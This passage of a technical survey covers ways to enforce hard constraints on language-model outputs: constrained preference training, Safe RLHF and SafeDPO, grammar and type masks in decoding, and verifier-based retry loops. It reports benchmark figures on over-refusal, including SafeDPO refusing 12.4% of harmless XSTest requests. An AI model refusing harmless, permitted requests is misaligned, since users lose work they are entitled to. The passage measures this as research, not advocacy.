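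$$\rho(x, y) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

A valid response that never appears in the dataset scores 0, the same as an invalid one, even if the model often writes it. This could happen to B because it is valid but clumsy. Running a verifier on the generated outputs would avoid the problem.

Gu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several methods. The two tasks were IFEval and writing product descriptions that include every supplied fact and add none.

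| Training | IFEval, constraints met | Descriptions, GPT-4o's score | Descriptions, human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 75.4 | 45 |
| Supervised | 78.3% | 82.6 | 60 |
| DPO | 33.3% | 5.4 | 0 |
| KTO | 54.4% | 72.6 | 49 |
| PPO with a fixed reward model | 75.6% | 89.7 | 81 |
| GAPO | 83.9% | 90.2 | 89 |

KTO did much better than DPO, but mainly because it did little harm. On IFEval it was slightly worse than no training. The data probably account for much of DPO's collapse. In DPO's derivation, $Z(x)$ cancels only when two outputs share a prompt, but these data pair one output with two prompts. DPO didn't damage IFEval scores this way in Cho and colleagues' experiments on ordinary pairs.

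GAPO's lead over supervised training on IFEval is less secure than the percentages make it look, because it amounts to only ten constraints. The test had 108 prompts, and the percentages correspond to 180 constraints in total. They also count each constraint individually. A response that meets two of its three constraints is still invalid, so these figures don't give the share of fully valid responses. GAPO missed 29 constraints, which could make as many as 29 of the 108 responses invalid, or far fewer if several misses fell in the same response. The product descriptions give stronger evidence for an absolute reward, because PPO with the fixed reward model beat supervised training there by 21 points in the human evaluation.

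### Safe RLHF: a separate cost and a limit

Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues proposed in 2023, separates the constraint from the preference. One model scores helpfulness, as in ordinary RLHF. A second, the cost model $c$, scores harm, with positive costs for unsafe responses and negative costs for safe ones. Annotators say which of two responses is more harmful and also mark each one safe or unsafe. For a pair in which $y_h$ is the more harmful, the cost model's loss is

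$$-\log \sigma\big(c(x, y_h) - c(x, y_s)\big) - \log \sigma\big(\ell_h\, c(x, y_h)\big) - \log \sigma\big(\ell_s\, c(x, y_s)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two fix the zero point by pushing unsafe responses above it and safe ones below. If C and D were the pair, and invalidity were the harm, both would get positive costs.

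As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out, training then maximises the reward subject to a limit $d$ on the average cost. PPO handles the limit through a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a price on each unit of cost:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;\text{ subject to }\; \mathbb{E}\big[c(x, y)\big] \leq d \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y) - \lambda\,(c(x, y) - d)\big]$$

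A penalty also keeps the model near the reference policy. Training raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost falls below the limit.

The multiplier adjusts the reward gap between valid and invalid outputs until the model meets the target, whereas a fixed reward leaves the gap at whatever value the developer chose. Suppose the cost function assigns 1 to an invalid output and 0 to a valid one, rewards are otherwise equal, 20% of outputs start out invalid and the limit is 0.1%. The odds of an invalid output then have to fall by a factor of about 250, which requires $\lambda/\beta \approx 5.5$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier would settle at about 0.55 without the developer having to calculate it.

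### A limit on the average allows individual violations

The limit applies to the average cost, so safe outputs can pay for unsafe ones. Suppose every violation costs 10, every safe output costs −1 and the limit is 0. A policy that violates the constraint with probability $p$ meets the limit if

$$10p - (1 - p) \leq 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad p \leq \tfrac{1}{11}$$

One output in eleven can be a violation, because the other ten cancel its cost. At a million invoices a day, that would be about 91,000 invalid files. If the cost model became more confident about valid invoices and scored them at −5, the same limit would allow one violation in three, even though the invoices would be no more valid than before.

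A verifier removes this particular trade. With a cost of 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass, the average cost is the invalidity rate, and a limit of 0.001 allows one invalid output in a thousand. But the average is still taken over prompts, so a model could meet that limit while failing every time on one prompt in a thousand.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee, which Safe RLHF lacks, that the trained model meets the cost limit. However, the limit still applies to the average cost. Being 95% sure that the average is below 0 doesn't mean that 95% of outputs are safe, and a policy that fails one time in eleven can still meet the limit on average cost.

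*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, so that high costs are no more likely than under the reference policy. Safe outputs therefore can't offset violations. If the constraint held exactly, the model's violation rate could not exceed the reference policy's, but the model could still fail 20% of the time if the reference policy did.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the frequency of violations directly. They prove that a bound on average harm doesn't control how often severe harm occurs, and replace it with a chance constraint:

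$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \leq \alpha$$

The setting is supervised fine-tuning, where new training data can make a model forget how to respond safely. $\Delta_i$ is how much the log-probability of the $i$-th stored safe answer has fallen since fine-tuning began. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, so at most 5% of the stored answers may lose more than about a tenth of their probability.

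Gradient training can't use a count that jumps from 0 to 1, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp, $\max(1 + 10(\Delta_i - \tau),\, 0)$. An answer that has lost nothing contributes 0, one at the threshold contributes 1, and one with $\Delta_i = 1.1$ contributes 11. Because the ramp is never lower than the count, meeting the limit on the ramp guarantees meeting it on the count. If an update would break the limit, the method changes the update as little as possible to prevent that. The guarantee assumes exact gradients, and Entesari and Fazlyab note that training on small batches can break the limit.

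They report better results than earlier defences on deliberately poisoned training data. The method falls short for hard constraints because it limits how many stored answers become less likely, not how many new outputs fail. A developer could apply the same idea to a verifier's verdicts on sampled outputs, but the chance constraint would then be identical to a limit on average cost where each output's cost is 0 or 1.

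### SafeDPO: a limit for every output

Hard requirements call for the constraint $c(x, y) \leq 0$ on every output the model can produce. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes this constraint as difficult to solve with neural networks because it covers every possible response, and constrains the average of $c$ instead. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, ICLR 2026) keeps the strict version. It gives every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity, so the formula for the optimal policy gives that response a probability of exactly zero.

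In training, this becomes a rule for editing preference pairs that carry safe/unsafe labels:

- If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair.
- If only the rejected response is safe, swap the two.
- If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

If a hurried labeler preferred the readable sentence D to the clumsy file B, the rule would turn the pair into B over D. It would discard C over D. The loss is DPO's with an additional margin $\Delta$ that applies only when one response is safe and the other isn't:

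$$-\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l) - (h_l - h_w)\Delta\big)$$

where $h$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the optimum, where the gap between safe and unsafe responses is already infinite.

Training never reduces the probability of unsafe responses to zero, because a softmax model always assigns them some probability. As with ordinary DPO, training can also shift probability to responses outside the pairs. Discarding pairs in which both outputs fail leaves little data for difficult tasks, where most pairs are of this kind.

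Swapping matters more than discarding, at least on XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe requests and 250 harmless ones that merely sound unsafe. GPT-5.1 judged the responses:

| Training | Safe responses to unsafe requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO on helpfulness, without pairs whose winner is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 81.5% | 4.0% |
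| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Removing pairs with unsafe winners stops DPO from reinforcing those responses, but it also discards data that could have taught the model to avoid them. SafeDPO keeps many of these pairs and swaps the winner and loser.

The 100% result comes from 200 requests, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and other tests were less favourable. On the SafeRLHF test set, GPT-4 classified all of SafeDPO's responses as safe, while a learned cost model classified about 97% as safe. Human annotators, who saw responses to 100 of the questions, judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's, so the strict formulation had no clear advantage over the average limit in the human evaluation.

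The theory also depends on an assumption that suits safety better than it suits files and programs. For every prompt, the reference policy must give safe responses a total probability of at least some $\delta > 0$. An appendix derives how large a finite penalty $M$ on unsafe responses would have to be to keep their total probability at or below $\varepsilon$ on every prompt. In effect, it is

$$M \geq (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log \frac{1 - \delta}{\delta} + \beta \log \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

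With $\beta = 0.5$, rewards that differ by at most 1 and a target of $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, a penalty of 3.8 is enough if the reference policy is safe at least 80% of the time on every prompt. If it is safe only 0.01% of the time on some prompt, the penalty has to be 9.1.

Kim and colleagues consider the assumption mild because a model can always refuse, and a refusal is safe. But a model that relies on refusing can also refuse harmless requests, as SafeDPO did with 12.4% of them. An invoice model can't fall back on refusing, because accounting software can't load a refusal or D.

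## Constrained decoding: what it guarantees and what it costs

Training leaves some probability on invalid outputs, no matter how developers label the data. Constrained decoding removes that probability during generation. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so developers can combine it with any kind of training, as long as their software can access the model's token probabilities.

### From a schema to a mask

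The method starts from a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output. Developers rarely have to write one for JSON. In Structured Outputs, the feature that OpenAI launched in August 2024, they supply a JSON schema and the software converts it into a grammar. A program called a grammar engine then takes part in every step of generation:

1. A parser reads the text so far and records its position in the grammar, including which brackets are still open.
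2. The engine works out which tokens could come next. It permits a token if at least one valid output begins with the text so far followed by that token.
3. The model computes a probability for every token, as usual.
4. The engine sets the probability of every other token to zero (this is the "mask") and rescales the rest so that they sum to one.
5. The software draws a token and returns to step 1. It can draw the end-of-output marker only if the text is already a complete valid output.

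Let $L$ be the set of valid outputs, each including its end marker, and $\mathrm{Pre}(L)$ the set of texts that begin at least one of them. After a text $s$, the masked probability of token $t$ is

$$q(t \mid x, s) = \frac{\pi(t \mid x, s)\,\mathbf{1}\{st \in \mathrm{Pre}(L)\}}{\sum_{t'} \pi(t' \mid x, s)\,\mathbf{1}\{st' \in \mathrm{Pre}(L)\}}$$

For the invoice to Marta Ruiz, suppose the schema fixes the order of the fields and forbids extra ones. Ignoring optional spaces, the mask changes as follows:

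| Text so far | Permitted next | Blocked, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `{` | "Marta", the first word of D |
| `{"` | `customer` | Any other field name |
| `… "quantity":` | The start of a number | A quotation mark, so the quantity can't be "three" |
| `… "total": 36` | Another digit, a decimal point or `}` | The end-of-output marker |
| `… "total": 36}` | The end-of-output marker | Any further text |

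The engine stops D, the English sentence, at its first word. It stops C in the fourth row, where the model would have ended its output with a brace still open. With the starting probabilities used before, the model ends there 60% of the time and writes the closing brace 40% of the time. Once the engine blocks the end marker, the closing brace has a probability of 100%, and C becomes A.

The invoice has a fixed depth of nesting, so a finite-state machine could track it with a fixed list of positions and rules for moving between them. Schemas that let elements nest to any depth need a parser with a stack, which can record any number of open brackets. This is why OpenAI chose context-free grammars, the standard formalism for nested structure.

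### Conditions of the guarantee

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, explain why the method works. Generation starts from an empty text, which can be extended to at least one valid output. Each permitted token leaves a text that can still be extended to a valid output, and the model can stop only when the text is complete. By induction, any output that ends is valid.

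The argument assumes that the output ends before the length limit, that the grammar describes the real requirement, and that the engine applies the grammar correctly. If the accounting software needs a date and the schema doesn't include one, every invoice generated under that schema will be useless.

Finally, the engine must determine from an unfinished text whether a valid ending exists. Ordinary validators and compilers can't do this, because they check complete files. A JSON validator would reject `{"customer": "Mar`, although nothing is wrong with it yet. For some requirements, such as passing tests, this check would also be of little use, because a half-written program can nearly always be completed so that it passes, if only by ignoring the faulty code and starting again. A mask based on this check would block almost nothing until it was too late for the model to recover sensibly.

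### How well the engines work

With masking, OpenAI's model scored 100% on the company's own benchmark, but Structured Outputs supports only part of the JSON Schema language. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 10,000 schemas that people had written for real software. They generated one output per schema with each constrained decoding engine and checked it with a separate validator. The open-source engines all ran with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, and an engine failed on a schema if it took more than 40 seconds to process the schema or more than 40 seconds to generate the output.

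The table shows the share of schemas for which each engine produced a valid output. Easy schemas have 10 to 30 fields, medium ones 30 to 100, and hard ones 100 to 500. The last column covers only the hard schemas that the engine accepted.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard, if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 65% | 38% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 86% | 69% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 75% | 57% | 39% | 63% |
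| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 59% | 29% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 29% | 12% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's row isn't directly comparable because its results come from a different and much stronger model. OpenAI's engine rejected about nine in ten hard schemas and produced valid outputs for all those it accepted. The open-source engines accepted far more but often failed on them. Outlines failed mainly because it timed out.

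Geng and colleagues also ran the open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 feature groups. XGrammar rejected a schema in only 3 groups but accepted at least one invalid record in 38. Guidance rejected a schema in 25 groups and accepted an invalid record in 1. For a hard constraint, rejecting a schema is much better than accepting invalid records, because a developer who gets an error can simplify the schema, while one whose engine silently skips a rule will believe that every file is valid. *JSONSchemaBench* comes partly from Guidance's developers, but *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), which presents a competing engine called GreatGramma, supports its finding that engines make mistakes, reporting that other tools often crash or produce incorrect outputs.

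These figures date from January 2025, and newer versions may do better. They still show that constrained decoding alone doesn't guarantee valid output. The developer also has to know that the engine supports every rule in the schema, or run an ordinary validator on the finished file.

### Speed

A vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens, and checking each one against the grammar at every step would be slow, so engines do much of this work in advance. OpenAI says its engine processes a typical new schema in under 10 seconds and a complex one in up to a minute, then reuses the result.

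With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Geng and colleagues measured a median of 15 to 17 milliseconds per token without masking. With masking, llama.cpp took 27 to 30, Outlines 30 to 47, and Guidance 6 to 9. Guidance can be faster than unmasked decoding because a schema often leaves only one possible continuation. After `{"`, for example, the invoice must continue with `customer": "`, so the engine can write those characters without running the model for each token.

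Programming languages have larger grammars, and engines for them have improved more recently. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) sorts parser states into classes with precomputed masks and reports speeds close to those of unmasked generation for Java, Go, Python and JSON schemas. For such grammars, slow generation is no longer a strong reason to avoid masking.

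### Extending the mask to types

A grammar can rule out syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, but these are a small share of the errors in programs. Mündler and colleagues examined programs in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which every value has a type, such as number or text. On average, 6% of the compile errors were syntax errors and 94% were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that accepts only text.

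The engine tracks the type of every variable as the model writes. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. Without the engine, CodeLlama 34B passed the number unchanged. The engine searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds `.toString()` and permits it, while blocking continuations that leave the argument as a number.

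Checking the whole vocabulary this way was so slow that every test reached a five-minute time limit. The engine instead draws a token from the model, checks it, and draws again without that token if it isn't allowed. This gives the same distribution as a full mask. With Gemma 2 2B, the first token drawn was allowed 99.4% of the time.

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models on TypeScript versions of the short programming tasks in HumanEval and MBPP. The table shows results for three of the models on HumanEval, with four attempts at each of 159 tasks, or 636 programs per model. The syntax column shows the best case, in which a syntax mask fixes every program with a syntax error.

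| Model | Compile errors, no mask | Syntax mask | Type mask | Passed all tests, no mask | Passed all tests, type mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 92 | 44 | 29.1% | 30.2% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 71 | 28 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 17 | 2 | 79.6% | 81.8% |

Averaged over the six models, the type mask cut compile errors by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, compared with 9% and 5% for the syntax mask. (A caption in the paper gives 74.8% and 56.0% for the type mask, but the figures for the individual models average to 75.3% and 52.1%.) The type mask also increased the time per task by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, with an unoptimised Python engine.

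The reductions may be somewhat overstated. The engine doesn't support all of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues used it only for programs that had failed to compile without it. Those programs got a second attempt, which would have fixed some of them even without a mask.

Errors remained because some outputs never ended. In one case, CodeLlama began to call `.sort` on a number. The engine blocked it, so the model generated `.toString` instead, then added one operation after another until it reached the length limit. Blocking a token can leave a model partway through text it would not otherwise have written, with no good way to continue.

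A program that compiles may still be wrong, and how often this happens depends on the model. Over the two collections, the type mask prevented compile errors in 26 of Gemma 2 27B's programs, and 17 of those passed their tests. It prevented compile errors in 99 programs from the much weaker Gemma 2 2B, but that model's test scores rose by the equivalent of only about 15 more passing programs.

### The odds between valid outputs

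Masking also changes which valid outputs the model writes. Suppose the first token is "a" with probability 0.9 or "b" with probability 0.1. The model goes on to a valid ending only 1% of the time after "a", but always does after "b".

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Both together | Share of outputs with masking | Share of the model's own valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
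| a | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | 8% |
| b | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 92% |

Both first tokens can lead to a valid output, so the mask permits both and doesn't change their probabilities. If the model samples "a", the mask then forces it to produce one of the rare valid endings. If the developer instead sampled without the mask and discarded the invalid outputs, only 8% of the remaining outputs would start with "a".

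Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, traced the distortion to one missing quantity. They define $c(s)$ as the probability that the model, continuing freely from the text $s$, will produce a valid output. To draw from the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs, the software would have to choose each token with probability

$$p(t \mid x, s) = \frac{\pi(t \mid x, s)\, c(st)}{\sum_{t'} \pi(t' \mid x, s)\, c(st')}$$

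Masking uses the same formula but replaces $c$ with 1 whenever $c$ is above zero, so it treats an ending the model would almost never reach the same as one it would always reach.

They demonstrated the effect with Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B model. When they asked for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, about 90% of the outputs did. Then they added a grammar that accepts only `00000` and five-digit strings that start with 1. Many of the accepted strings end in 1, but only 30% of the masked outputs did, because each time the model started with 0, the mask forced it to write four more zeros. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that the same distortion occurs when engines combine masking with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation by drafting several tokens at once.

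The distortion can sometimes help. Of the four invoices, A and B start at 20% and 30%, so restricting the model's own distribution to valid files would give A 40% and B 60%. Masking gives A 62.5% and B 37.5%, because every output that would have become C becomes A instead. This shift helps because A is the better invoice, but masking can also override what the model learned from preference training. A developer may have used thousands of pairs to set the odds between two valid outputs, and the mask will change those odds if one of them shares its opening with many failures.

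How much masking can distort depends on how often the model fails without it. Rescaling only ever raises the probability of permitted tokens, so no valid output becomes less probable than it was. If the invalidity rate for a prompt is $\varepsilon$, the valid outputs keep their original total of $1 - \varepsilon$, and masking can misplace only the remaining $\varepsilon$. For any set of outputs $S$, provided generation always ends, it follows that

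$$|q(S) - p(S)| \leq \varepsilon$$

If the model's output for a prompt is valid 93% of the time, masking therefore shifts no share by more than 7 percentage points. In the example with "a" and "b", where the output is invalid 89% of the time, the shift is 82 points. Training that lowers the invalidity rate is still useful under a mask, because it reduces how far the mask can shift the shares.

### Correcting the distortion

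The simplest way to sample from the model's valid outputs without distortion is rejection sampling, which draws complete outputs and discards the invalid ones. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) contrasts this with masking. Rejection sampling takes about nine attempts per valid output in the example with "a" and "b", and it can take far too many for a long file under a strict grammar.

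Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, learns $c$ from repeated masked samples. It starts with masking's assumption that $c = 1$ for every permitted text. After each sample, it goes back over the text from the end and lowers the estimates using

$$c(s) = \sum_t \pi(t \mid x, s)\, c(st)$$

Suppose the first sample begins with "a". The engine then records that the permitted endings had a total probability of 0.01 and lowers $c(a)$ to that value. The next sample has an 8% chance of beginning with "a", which is exactly the correct probability.

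Real grammars have far more branches, and ASAp gathers information only about those it has sampled. Park and colleagues prove that its estimates converge to the true values, but only as the number of samples grows without limit. They drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems with Mistral-7B, and on some the distribution barely improved. On one problem that involved writing a short logical formula, ASAp produced the correct answer in 1,588 of the 2,000 samples, compared with 12 for ordinary masking. On another, ASAp produced it in 69, compared with 363 for masking, because ASAp was converging slowly and masking happened to favour the most likely answer. Drawing 2,000 samples would be impractical for an invoice service that needs one file per request.

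A newer method, SHIM, learns the correction in advance. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bases it on the fact that the parser's position helps predict whether the output will end validly. SHIM draws 1,000 unmasked outputs for a grammar and labels each one by whether it parses. It then fits a small statistical model that estimates $c$ from the parser's position, any half-finished word and the next token. During generation, the engine multiplies each permitted token's probability by that estimate.

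They compared the methods on 14 grammars for formulas, again with Mistral-7B. The first column is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model's own valid outputs, so lower is better:

| | Average divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.16 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.35 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, simplest full version | 0.04 | 2.52 |

SHIM was slightly faster than masking, probably because it avoids openings that force a long ending. Results on database queries were mixed. SHIM was worse than masking on one of the four grammars tested, while ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single output from a full query grammar. The comparison measures only how closely each method follows the model's distribution, not whether the formulas and queries were correct. Following the distribution closely is an advantage only if that distribution favors good outputs.

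Developers can also adapt the model to the mask. Because the mask enforces the format, all the training can go into the content. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning without example answers. A frozen copy of the model supplies the reward, which depends on how probable the output is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from the output. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this raised the quality of masked outputs by an average of 9.8 points, with no added overhead during generation.

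### Does a strict format harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) compared free-text answers with answers in a required format and found that strict formats could lower accuracy on reasoning tasks, although they helped with some classification tasks. When models answered in free text and then converted the answer to the required format, they did almost as well as with free text alone.

In a reply that Geng and colleagues cite, Will Kurt blamed poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues ran three of the disputed reasoning tasks using Kurt's prompts and a JSON format with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Llama-3.1-8B solved 80.1% of grade-school maths problems without masking and between 81.6% and 83.8% with it, depending on the engine. On the other two tasks, masking made no difference or helped by up to about 3 points, so at least on these tasks,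 masking with a format that leaves room for reasoning did not lower accuracy.

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explains why that room matters. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and it solves longer problems by writing down intermediate steps. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer in a single step. The paper proves that when the set of possible answers is finite, a masked model can solve only a limited class of problems. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network is almost certainly outside that class, but a model that can write out its steps can solve it. The proof doesn't extend to grammars with infinitely many outputs, such as a JSON schema with a free-text field.

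Their method, also called CRANE, turns the mask on and off. The model reasons freely until it writes an opening delimiter, such as `<<`. The engine then applies the grammar until the closing delimiter. Banerjee and colleagues tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths word problems in which the answer has to be a formula. These are averages over the nine models they tried:

| | Correct | Well-formed |
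|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no mask | 27% | 86% |
| Answer only, with mask | 28% | 96% |
| Reasoning and answer, no mask | 32% | 89% |
| Free reasoning, then masked answer (CRANE) | 37% | 94% |

The first two rows differ only in the mask, and their accuracy is nearly the same. The loss in accuracy comes from leaving out the reasoning. With reasoning, masking the final formula added about 5 points, because without the mask some correct ideas had ended in malformed formulas. CRANE also produced longer outputs, with model averages ranging from 131 to 269 tokens, compared with 17 to 36 for masked answers alone.

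CRANE's outputs weren't always well-formed. The mask has no effect if the model never writes the opening delimiter, and the test had a 600-token limit. A developer who needs a guarantee can put the reasoning in a field of the schema, as Geng and colleagues did, or have the model reason first and then make a separate masked request for the file.

### Valid files with wrong contents

When a mask blocks the token the model was about to write, the replacement may be well-formed but wrong. Geng and colleagues describe a model about to write 89,000 where the grammar allows only digits. The engine blocks the comma, and the model may continue with 890000. If the shop assistant forgets to mention the price of the paper, a good model might reply with a question, but the mask blocks the question and forces the model to write a number. Without the mask, the accounting software would have rejected the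 reply and somebody would have noticed the missing price.

A stricter engine could catch some of these errors. Once the invoice lists three boxes at 12 euros each, the total has to be 36, and an engine that could multiply would block 63. But it could only check whether the invoice was consistent with itself. If the model wrote two boxes and a total of 24, the invoice would pass, and Marta Ruiz would still get the wrong bill. The engine couldn't catch that error because the correct quantity depends on what the shop assistant asked for, which isn't in the invoice grammar.

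Banerjee and colleagues show a real case of the same kind. In one problem, a man hires a vehicle and gets some hours free. The masked model wrote a formula that parsed correctly but charged him for the free hours.

Type constraints have the same limit. A function that computes an invoice total as `quantity + unit_price` adds two numbers and returns a number, so the type mask permits every token in it. For the three boxes of paper, it returns 15. Somebody has to finish the program and run it to find the mistake.

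## Checking finished outputs, and how verifiers go wrong

A mask acts while the model is still writing, so it can apply only rules that make sense for half a file. A verifier works on the finished output and, if the output is a program, can run it. The simplest system of this kind works as follows:

1. The model writes a complete output.
2. The verifier checks it.
3. If the output passes, the system delivers it.
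4. If it fails, the system discards it and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
5. If every attempt fails, the system abstains, which means that it returns an error or hands the request to a person.

If the verifier never accepts an invalid output, this loop strictly enforces correctness, because it never delivers an invalid output however badly the developer trained the model. The model's quality still affects how long users wait and how often they get an error instead of an invoice.

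### How many attempts it takes

If each attempt is valid with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. Therefore

$$P(\text{at least one valid output}) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

A model that succeeds only 30% of the time produces at least one valid output in ten attempts 97% of the time. Since the loop stops at the first success, it needs only 3.2 attempts on average. The number of attempts grows quickly as the pass rate falls:

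| Pass rate per attempt | Chance of success within 10 attempts | Attempts needed for a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 30% | 97% | 20 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 688 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 6,905 |
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

The attempts have to be random draws, because greedy decoding would produce the same failure every time. The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using an average pass rate makes retries look better than they are. Suppose a model passes 60% of the time on half its prompts and never on the other half. Its average pass rate is 30%, and applying the formula to that average gives a 97% chance of success in ten attempts, but ten attempts succeed on about 50% of prompts.

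In the last row of the table, no valid output exists. A false mathematical statement has no proof, so every attempt to prove it fails. This is the only case in which $p$ is exactly zero, since a softmax model gives every possible text some probability, but a pass rate of one in a billion is no different in practice. When no valid output exists, only abstaining satisfies the constraint, because a system that always delivers its best attempt will deliver an invalid one.

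Failures alone don't show whether a request is impossible or just difficult. Ten failures in a row are unusual if the pass rate is 30%, but they happen 90% of the time if it is 1%. The developer has to choose a limit on attempts and accept that the system will sometimes give up on a request it could have met. When it does, a person can fill in the invoice.

### Ten CAD programs for each scan

Repeated sampling reduced invalid outputs from CAD-Recode, an earlier model that writes CAD programs from point clouds. Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues report that almost 10% of its programs for the noisy scans in CC3D were invalid. When its developers generated ten programs per object and kept the one whose shape overlapped most with the target, the invalidity rate fell below 0.5%. Average overlap rose from 60% to 74%, but inference took ten times as long.

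If every object had the same 10% failure rate and the attempts were independent, all ten attempts would fail for only one object in ten billion. A remaining failure rate near 0.5% would mean that the failures cluster on a few objects that the model nearly always gets wrong, and more attempts would help little with those.

Most of the extra computation went into shape accuracy. A system that only needed a valid program could stop at the first one that ran. The first program would run for about nine in ten objects, and the rest would need at most nine more programs each, so the average would be no more than about 1.9 programs per object. The gain in overlap is harder to reproduce in use, because measuring overlap requires the true shape. A user with only a scan would have to compare each candidate with the scanned points.

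Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues wanted similar gains without slower inference, so they used reinforcement learning. Their model reached an invalidity rate of 0.2% on CC3D point clouds with a single program per object. A developer who expects many requests can therefore do the extra sampling once, during training. Retries are still useful for the failures that remain after training.

### Trying again with the error message

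Retrying from scratch discards whatever the verifier reported about the previous attempt. For invoice C, a parser would report that the file ended with a brace still open, and a model given that message could probably fix the file immediately.

Tan tested a more elaborate version with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a machine can check. The system breaks a proof into smaller goals, passes the checker's messages back to the model and revises the parts that fail. It solved 69.2% of a pilot set of programming tasks. A system that used the same model but repaired its attempts directly solved 46.2%. The pilot set may have been as small as 13 tasks, since these figures match 9/13 and 6/13. On a larger collection, the system solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks.

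Feedback makes a later attempt more likely to succeed, and it doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as the verifier still decides what to deliver. Some systems leave that decision to the model. In *IterCAD*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a CAD program from engineering drawings, compare it with the drawings, and either revise it or stop. They report that more programs run and that the shapes are more accurate than with a single attempt. But the model can stop too early, in which case the system delivers a faulty program. They also made the revision examples by altering correct programs so that the shape changed but the program still ran, so the examples include no programs that crash, which are the easiest failures for an outside check to catch.

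### A pass mark or the highest score

Best-of-N sampling, which delivers whichever output a reward model scores highest, delivers something even when every candidate fails. A pass/fail gate would deliver nothing.

A reward model with an outside option can also act as a gate, because a score above zero means that annotators would probably accept the output. But picking the highest-scoring candidate and then checking whether its score exceeds zero becomes less reliable as the number of candidates grows. Suppose every candidate is invalid, but each has a 2% chance of mistakenly scoring above zero. The system then accepts an invalid output 2% of the time with one candidate and 48% of the time with 32, because only one candidate has to score above zero.

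Rho (2025), in *A Contextual Quality Reward Model for Reliable and Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, measured this effect in the film-review experiment with the simulated annotator. With more candidates, the average quality of the selected reviews improved, but the reward model also approved more reviews that the sentiment classifier rated unacceptable. These false acceptances rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32.

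Rho's remedy is to raise the pass mark as the number of candidates grows. For a set of difficult prompts, let $F(r)$ be the share of single responses that score no more than $r$. The highest of $N$ independent scores is below $\tau$ with probability $F(\tau)^N$, so Rho chooses the threshold $\tau_N$ that satisfies

$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0)$$

If 98% of single responses to a prompt score below zero, raising the threshold as the system draws more candidates can keep the chance of accepting any of them at 2%. For 32 candidates, the threshold must be at the 99.94th percentile of single-response scores. In the experiment, it rose from 0.26 for 4 candidates to 0.75 for 32.

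With two batches of 16 candidates and these thresholds, false acceptances fell from 210 to 63, a drop of 70%. Rho's counts also show what each rule would deliver over 2,000 tests:

| Rule | Delivered | Unacceptable among those delivered | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
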